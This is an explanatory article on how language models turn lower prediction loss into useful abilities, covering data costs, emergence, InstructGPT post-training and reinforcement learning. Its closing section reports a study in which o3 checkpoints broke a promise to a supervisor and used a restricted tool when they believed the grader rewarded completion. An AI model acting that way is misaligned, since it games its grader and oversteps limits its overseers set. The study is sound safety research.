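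### Common tasks and rare ones

A broad corpus covers some tasks millions of times and others hardly at all, and this affects how well models do them. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, tested the effect with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "milk" into "zvyx", while a shift of 2 turns it into "oknm". Both use the same procedure, but rot-13 is far more common online, where people have long used it to hide spoilers and punchlines.

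GPT-4 did better with the common shift than with the rare one in both encoding and decoding. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the text's length and probability. GPT-3.5 showed the same difference in decoding, but it encoded too few texts correctly (2% for rot-13 and none for a shift of 2) for the comparison to mean much.

A model can do better by working through a word one letter at a time. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested all 25 possible shifts on words sorted into five groups by probability. Step-by-step prompts greatly improved the results, but memorization and the probability of the answer still affected them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before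 answering. o1 made large gains, but it was still more accurate on probable examples and common tasks, and needed fewer reasoning tokens for them.

Since o1 dates from 2024, its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A model that can run code can also avoid this weakness, because a one-line program decodes every shift equally well. The cipher tests are still useful for showing where the weakness comes from. The tested models depended partly on how often a kind of task occurred in the training text, which is a much milder restriction than an n-gram model's dependence on how often an exact sequence occurred.

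A very large corpus can be useful even when it barely improves the average loss, because it contains more text on rare skills. If one token in ten million relates to some skill, a corpus of a billion tokens has only 100 tokens on it, about a paragraph, while a corpus of 10 trillion has a million, about ten novels' worth.

### What the text costs and how much is left

A model that does many tasks can spread its training cost over all of them. Suppose training costs $50 million. If the model does one task, and customers use it a million times, training adds $50 to the cost of each use. If it does a thousand such tasks, training adds five cents. A table of counts costs much less to build, but each new field needs its own table.

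The low price of training text has helped too. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models from scratch. It assumes that they write 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a novel costs $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560, about a four-hundredth of what its fifteenth edition actually cost. Even so, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. For eight of the ten companies examined, the cost would have exceeded a tenth of annual revenue.

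Developers scraped most of the text from the web for almost nothing. The replacement cost is not a market price, since people wrote those pages for other reasons and any number of developers can train on the same page. Kandpal and Raffel use the figure to argue that writers deserve payment. The figure also implies that part of the commercial success of LLMs comes from text their developers mostly got for free.

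The supply of text is limited, however. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock. Hoffmann projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training compute.

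Expanding the training corpus from 5 trillion tokens to the full stock of 300 trillion would lower perplexity by less than 4%, if the corrected Chinchilla law held that far. The shortage of text is more serious in particular fields, such as mathematics, code and languages with little written text (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*).

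Developers can get more out of a limited supply of text by training on it more than once. A second pass doesn't improve a plain n-gram table, because it doubles every count and leaves the ratios unchanged. For neural networks, Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The value of repeated tokens then declines, falling to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

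Too many passes make a network overfit, meaning it fits accidents of the training text and predicts new text worse. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. They then used each law to choose a network size and number of passes for a corpus of 500 million tokens and a fixed training budget. The original law gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, with a perplexity of 20.4. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, with a perplexity of 17.7. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined several passes with stronger safeguards against overfitting, larger networks and averages of separately trained models. In tests with 200 million tokens, it estimated that this combination would need 5.17 times less text than its baseline for the same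 result.

Publishers have begun to charge for their text, but increasingly for uses other than training. Rob Kelly, whose log of deals appears in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), finds that training is becoming less common in them. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take out a collective licence that bases payment on how an AI product uses an article in its answers. Using the article only to check a fact may bring a smaller payment. Middlemen also resell scraped content, a business estimated at $1 billion according to Pachal (2026) in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, and very little of that money reaches the newsrooms that produced the content. Much of what these buyers want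 is recent text to put in a model's context.

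## How lower prediction error becomes useful ability

Generalisation, long contexts and broad training text all lower a model's loss, but customers don't pay for low loss itself. LLMs don't look much better than n-gram models when judged by loss alone. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers often compare them in *bits per character*, which is the total loss on a text, measured in base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of characters.

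*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) describes a trigram model built at IBM from 583 million words of news, parliamentary debates, office correspondence and other text. Its prediction error was 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a million words of varied prose printed in 1961. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent LLM, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, had a loss of 2.56 nats per token (3.69 bits) on 925 stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token, that is about 1 bit per character.

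The two figures come from different texts, and Llama's training text may have included some of the stories. A comparison on a single file is fairer. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how far they compress the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. It also counts the size of the decompression program, so that storing the text there gives no advantage. In its 2009 table, ppmd, a program that predicts each character from Markov contexts of varying length, needed 1.47 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character). A related program called durilca, tuned for this file and given 13 gigabytes of memory, needed 1.02. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 0.85 for transformer-based methods, only a sixth less than durilca. The file includes Wikipedia's markup, which is full of exact repetition and probably makes the Markov programs look better than they would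 on plain text.

Measuring the gap per character also makes it look small. The Brown Corpus has about 5.9 characters per word, counting spaces and punctuation. If an LLM reached 1 bit per character on this corpus, the saving of 0.75 bits per character would be 4.4 bits per word. The LLM would then assign each actual word about 21 times as much probability on average. Over a 20-word sentence, the factor would be about 10^26.

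Brown and colleagues called their trigram model "almost moronic" as linguistics because it ignores meaning and the structure of a text. But they noted that in tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation, a lower loss led directly to better performance. In those systems, the language model mostly helps choose between candidate sentences. When a model has to write the answer itself, it matters more which tokens it predicts well.

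### Averages and the tokens that matter

An average loss can hide errors on the few tokens that matter, such as the payment deadline in the contract, a number, a negation or a variable name, because ordinary tokens dominate the average. Scheibner and colleagues found that models predict many of these ordinary tokens with near certainty.

Suppose a shop accepts claims for 30 days, and a customer's claim arrives after 33. The correct reply is "Your claim was not approved because it arrived 3 days late." Counting the full stop, it has twelve tokens. Two invented models give these probabilities to the correct tokens:

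| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten other tokens | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "not" | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| "3" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average loss | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Chance of getting both "not" and "3" right | 2% | 81% |

Model A has a slightly lower loss, but it will nearly always send the customer a wrong answer. Model B assigns less probability to the ordinary words because it also assigns some to "request" for "claim" and "rejected" for "not approved", and neither substitution would harm the customer.

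Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put the same distinction into a formula:

P(answer | question) = e^(−loss on that answer after that question)

Here the loss is the total over the answer's tokens. The pretraining loss is an average over all tokens in all documents, and some kinds of document are much harder to predict than others. If the training text contained nothing like the question, the answer's probability also depends on how well the model generalises.

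### Errors over many steps

Small gains in predicting the tokens that matter can have large effects when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is p^n. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the success rate of a 100-step task from about 37% to about 90%.

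The same formula gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down when the tasks that models can complete are getting much longer.

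Real errors need not ruin the result, though, because a model can detect and correct them. If it corrects nine out of ten errors before they do damage, 99% reliability per step becomes in effect 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This works well in programming, where a failed test often shows that something is wrong. A trigram generator could not use the error message, because each word it generates depends only on the previous two.

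Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models that were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Long contexts explained part of the fall, but models also made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem. Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced it and allowed them to complete much longer tasks. The formula p^n can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on whether a model tends to repair its errors or build on them.

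### Gmail Smart Compose

Google measured how a lower loss affected suggestions when it developed Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to continue a sentence as the user types. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained and tested models on about 8 billion English messages. The feature shows a suggestion only if the model is confident enough. To compare the models, the researchers set each one's confidence threshold so that all of them made suggestions equally often. They counted a suggestion as an exact match if every word was what the user had written.

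| | Smallest LSTM | Largest transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 80 million | 310 million |
| Loss per word | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| Exact match, one-word suggestions | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| Exact match, two words | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Exact match, three words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Exact match, five words | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Exact match, all lengths | 67.0% | 67.7% |

One-word suggestions barely improved, while five-word suggestions improved by 12 percentage points. Compounding explains some of this, since raising per-word accuracy from about 80% to about 85% raises the chance of getting five words right from 31.8% to 43.9%. But the five-word figures can't be calculated from the one-word figures, because the suggestions at each length are different, and many of the one-word suggestions may be easier.

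The total hardly changed because most suggestions were short. A larger LSTM had the best overall match, 68.3%, although both transformers had a lower loss. Chen and colleagues suspect that the loss improved mostly where the model was unsure and the feature would rarely have shown a suggestion anyway. The largest transformer also took about four times as long per suggestion as the smallest LSTM. Google needed 90% of responses within 60 milliseconds, and the researchers judged the transformers too slow.

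Adding a small n-gram model for each user helped more than improving the neural model. Google trained each n-gram model with Katz backoff on the user's sent mail and averaged its probabilities with those of the neural model. After launch, users accepted about 6% more suggestions and exact matches rose by 10%, both in relative terms. Replacing the smallest LSTM with the largest transformer had raised overall exact matches by only 1% in relative terms, although that was in a laboratory test. A model trained on a user's writing can be more useful for finishing that person's stock phrases than a better general model. The five-word results suggest that the better general model helps when the user wants more text at a time.

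### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Models sometimes gain abilities suddenly even though their loss falls steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores jumped. On the MMLU exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

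Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when shown one solved example, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, each a separate token, and four models of increasing size get each digit right with these probabilities:

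| Probability of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Probability of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score exactly zero and seem to lack the ability. The last column is calculated as if errors were independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but their results with real models followed roughly the same pattern.

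"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden jumps in ability occurred under two all-or-nothing scores, one for an exact match and one for ranking the correct option first. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably strict score.

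Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores were still flat. They doubted that a lack of partial credit could explain everything, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

Du and colleagues then trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the scores of models with equal loss, rather than equal size, on twelve tests. Eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, improved from the start. The other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. That figure applies only to this training text and its tokens. For the exam questions, they also measured the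 probability the models assigned to the correct option. This score has no built-in threshold, yet it began to rise at about the same loss.

Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that started from different random values and were trained to add numbers. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score, so chance can determine whether a network learns a task well. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

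*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still show jumps when scored differently. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's threshold for a jump, although the rise from 20% to 90% looks like one. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

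Strict scoring probably explains most of the jumps on long exact answers, but it can't explain all of the results above. The dispute matters less to people who use a model than to researchers trying to forecast progress. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that choosing a score also means deciding what counts as mastering a task. An invoice total with four of its five digits correct is still wrong, and a program with one misspelled variable may not run. Customers often judge by the strict score, so a model can suddenly become useful to them even if its probabilities improved smoothly.

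### Predicting task scores from loss

Developers want to know how well a large model will do a task before they pay to train it. Scaling laws predict the model's loss, but developers still need a way to predict its task score from that loss.

If the training text stays the same, loss is a good guide to ability. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes got the same scores when they had the same loss, however many tokens they had trained on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later evidence that this also holds across different network designs and ways of dividing text into tokens. They also compared two versions of the transformer and found that, as loss fell, the accuracy of both followed the same curve on several tests. A developer can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities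 will come with that loss.

The shape of that curve is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. These results don't contradict the finding that equal loss brings equal ability, since two models can follow the same irregular curve.

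Models trained on different text, however, can have equal loss but unequal abilities. The 2025 study compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. When the study measured loss on C4, models with equal loss did equally well on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, whichever collection they had trained on. When it measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag, even with a worse loss. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of code, which lowers the loss on code but doesn't help much with everyday situations. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss even reversed which collection looked better.

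One remedy is to use a model's losses on individual tokens instead of their average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's future scores from these losses and its past scores. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula based on the average loss.

These studies compare neural networks only with each other, so the rule that equal loss brings equal ability may not hold for models that use n-gram counts. Adding Infini-gram's counts to neural models lowered their perplexity but could make their open-ended writing worse.

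## How further training turns a text predictor into one that completes tasks

A model could predict web text perfectly and still be a poor assistant. Suppose a user types "Write a short email declining a wedding invitation." On the web, a line like this is often part of a worksheet and is followed by another exercise, perhaps "Write to your landlord about a broken boiler." A model with a low loss on web text gives that continuation a high probability, and lowering the loss further only makes the worksheet more realistic. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

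Users of early LLMs worked around this by putting a few sample requests with answers before their own request, so that an answer became the most probable continuation. Post-training makes models answer by default, without such examples.

### From imitation to rewards

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 in three steps and called the result InstructGPT. In the first step, they trained the network to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. Using about 13,000 prompts, the network learned to predict these answers token by token, with the same loss formula as in pretraining but different text. The loss on held-out answers began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes improved the ratings people gave, so the researchers trained for sixteen passes.

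The second step used preferences, since it is easier to judge answers than to write them. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. Its training minimises:

loss = average of −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

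The function σ converts a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not used in training. Contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

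The third step was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of:

r(prompt, answer) − β log(P_new(answer | prompt) / P_start(answer | prompt))

Here P_start is the probability under the model from the imitation step, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that model. The reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, so without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd answers that score well.

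For a single prompt, the best compromise multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose good answers together start with a probability of 10% and each has a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. The probability of a good answer rises to 45% if β is 0.5 and to 86% if β is 0.25. Multiplying cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero.

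In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the reward model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the program returns 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This needs no human ratings, so developers can run it on a large scale.

A common method, set out in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the resulting parameter update, which amounts to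 an ordinary next-token training step on the model's own answer, multiplied by the advantage, so a negative advantage makes the answer less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### A reward in a count table

A developer could apply the same rewards to a table. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) defines a tabular model with a separate score for every pair of prompt and answer. Each update changes only one entry, as in a table of n-gram counts. The learner therefore has to visit almost every pair it needs to know about, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

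Suppose three models each begin a reply with "Summary" 10% of the time, and training rewards this after the prompt "Summarise this email" until the probability reaches 86%. A trigram table stores the change in its row for "this email". A table of whole prompts stores it in the row for that prompt. A network stores it in shared weights, which carry it to other prompts in proportion to the overlap of their vectors. If the vectors of the three prompts below are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the probabilities of "Summary" after training are:

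| Prompt | Trigram table | Table of whole prompts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this email (rewarded) | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Summarise this report | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Delete this email | 86% | 10% | 14% |

(The vectors are invented. The reward adds 4 to the log odds of "Summary" for the first prompt, and the network adds 3.6 and 0.4 for the others.)

The trigram table fails to summarise the report and summarises an email that the user wants to delete, because its row records only the last two words of the prompt, not the request. The table of whole prompts avoids that mistake but would need a reward for every possible request. Backoff would not help, because it also groups prompts by their last words.

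InstructGPT's post-training generalised to kinds of instructions that were rare in its data. Over 96% of that data was in English and very little concerned code, but the model could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

### InstructGPT

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two networks had the same basic design, so a small amount of human feedback outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prompt with sample answers. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of cases against 41%).

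The test prompts came mostly from customers using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT by about the same margin. These ratings measured preference and did not check whether a task had been done. InstructGPT also still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

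The choice of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the collections' focus on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

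Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step reversed most of these drops without making the answers less popular.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

InstructGPT's training mostly changed how the model used what it had learned from the web. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checked results does more than that.

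Yue and colleagues tested this by letting models try each problem many times and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their starting models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

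Further training can raise a model's average first-attempt accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before this training, and 95% and 0% of the time afterward. Its average first-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 47.5%. But the original model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 128 attempts, and the trained model will never solve it.

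Later studies found similar results in other settings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models, which already reasoned at length. Most of the gains came from finishing before the token limit or from more often solving problems that the starting model could already solve sometimes. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points.

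*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain all of the starting model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 arithmetic problems it rarely got right and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing also rarely produces code that passes a full set of tests.

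The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of characters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including in combinations it had never practised and in chains of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not teach it to do this. Reinforcement learning on single functions improved only the model's use of single functions, so the training tasks had to include combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from a similar experiment, in which reinforcement learning extended short combinations to longer ones but had no effect unless the model had already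 seen some combinations.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Qu taught small models both operations separately, gave some of them worked examples of combinations, and put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on new combinations were:

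| Examples of combinations | First attempt, before and after | Within 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

With no examples, the model could carry out each operation almost perfectly but never produced a full solution that training could reward. With 300 examples, it could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. With 100 examples, reinforcement learning also greatly increased the share of problems it could solve at all. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from zero to 48% without any examples. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once before reinforcement learning, and those successes were apparently enough for the training to build on.

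*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) states the same condition in its title and finds that a model learns a new action after a predictable number of groups in which that action won. Rewards for partial progress can loosen this condition. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), such rewards raised a behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50% where rewards for complete success had failed.

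Longer tasks leave more room for new combinations of familiar steps. If each of 20 steps has a probability of one half, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million, so a model can be capable of every step and almost never produce the sequence. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. On these tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of the starting models however many attempts the researchers allowed. The trained models were better at choosing steps after an error, but not in general. In a programming task, the trained model made the better choice only 47% of the time when both models faced the same situation, but 67% of the time after a deliberately inserted error. After such errors, it went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, against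 22.9% for the starting model. Its lead shrank or disappeared when few turns were left to recover.

Reinforcement learning seems able to build new abilities out of old ones if the starting model occasionally succeeds. This condition rules out most n-gram models. Suppose a program needs 100 particular tokens. A model that gives each token a 95% probability will write the program about once in 170 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. A model that gives each token a 10% probability will write it about once in 10^100 attempts.

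For most users, the dispute matters less than the rise in first-attempt accuracy, because a model that is right once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can easily recognise the right answer.

### Reasoning and tools

A network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so if it answers immediately, a hard question gets about as much computation as an easy one. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers. To apply F, G and F to 48215, a model can write 82154, then 12154, then 21541. It needs to carry out only one operation at a time, and each result stays in the context for the next operation. A trigram generator could write the same number of tokens, but it could no longer use the first result after writing two more words.

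Letting a model write more can raise its score a lot. Yang picked out problems on which reinforcement learning had helped models finish and score better within a limit of 4,000 tokens. Within that limit, the trained models got 68% of these problems right and the starting models got 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80%. Some of what looks like better reasoning in a trained model is therefore better use of a limited number of tokens, which still matters to anyone who pays for them.

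Tools give a model facts that are not in its prompt or parameters. In the setup Zhu and colleagues describe, the model writes an action, such as a search, a database query or a program to run. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then predicts its next action from the whole history.

A model without tools such as web search is limited to what was in its training text. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, a couple of days after a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Asked what mathematicians had believed before the announcement, Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample. A web search could have put the announcement in Claude's context.

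### Two results that no training text contained

Claude had helped find that counterexample, one of two mathematical results in 2026 that LLMs could not have copied, because nobody had written them down before.

The other concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where *C* is a constant. This number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof, which outside mathematicians checked, constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician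 Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics or for this problem. It used advanced methods from algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to matter here. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the methods were already known, but their use on this kind of problem appears to be new. In this respect, the result combines existing skills, though in a far more demanding way than F followed by G.

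The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if a certain determinant, the Jacobian, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some polynomial map reverses the original. The counterexample has three variables:

F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

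Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check these three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), points out that every coefficient of the determinant except the constant must be zero. There could be as many as 1,329 of these coefficients, while a general polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks brute force is highly unlikely to find such an example.

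People still contributed to the work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map, and Ramos and colleagues report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer. Both mathematical results are new and provably correct, but neither shows how much pretraining contributed compared with reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

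### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn more reward, and it serves the user's wishes only as far as the reward reflects them. A model can therefore learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to satisfy the user.

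The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

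| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

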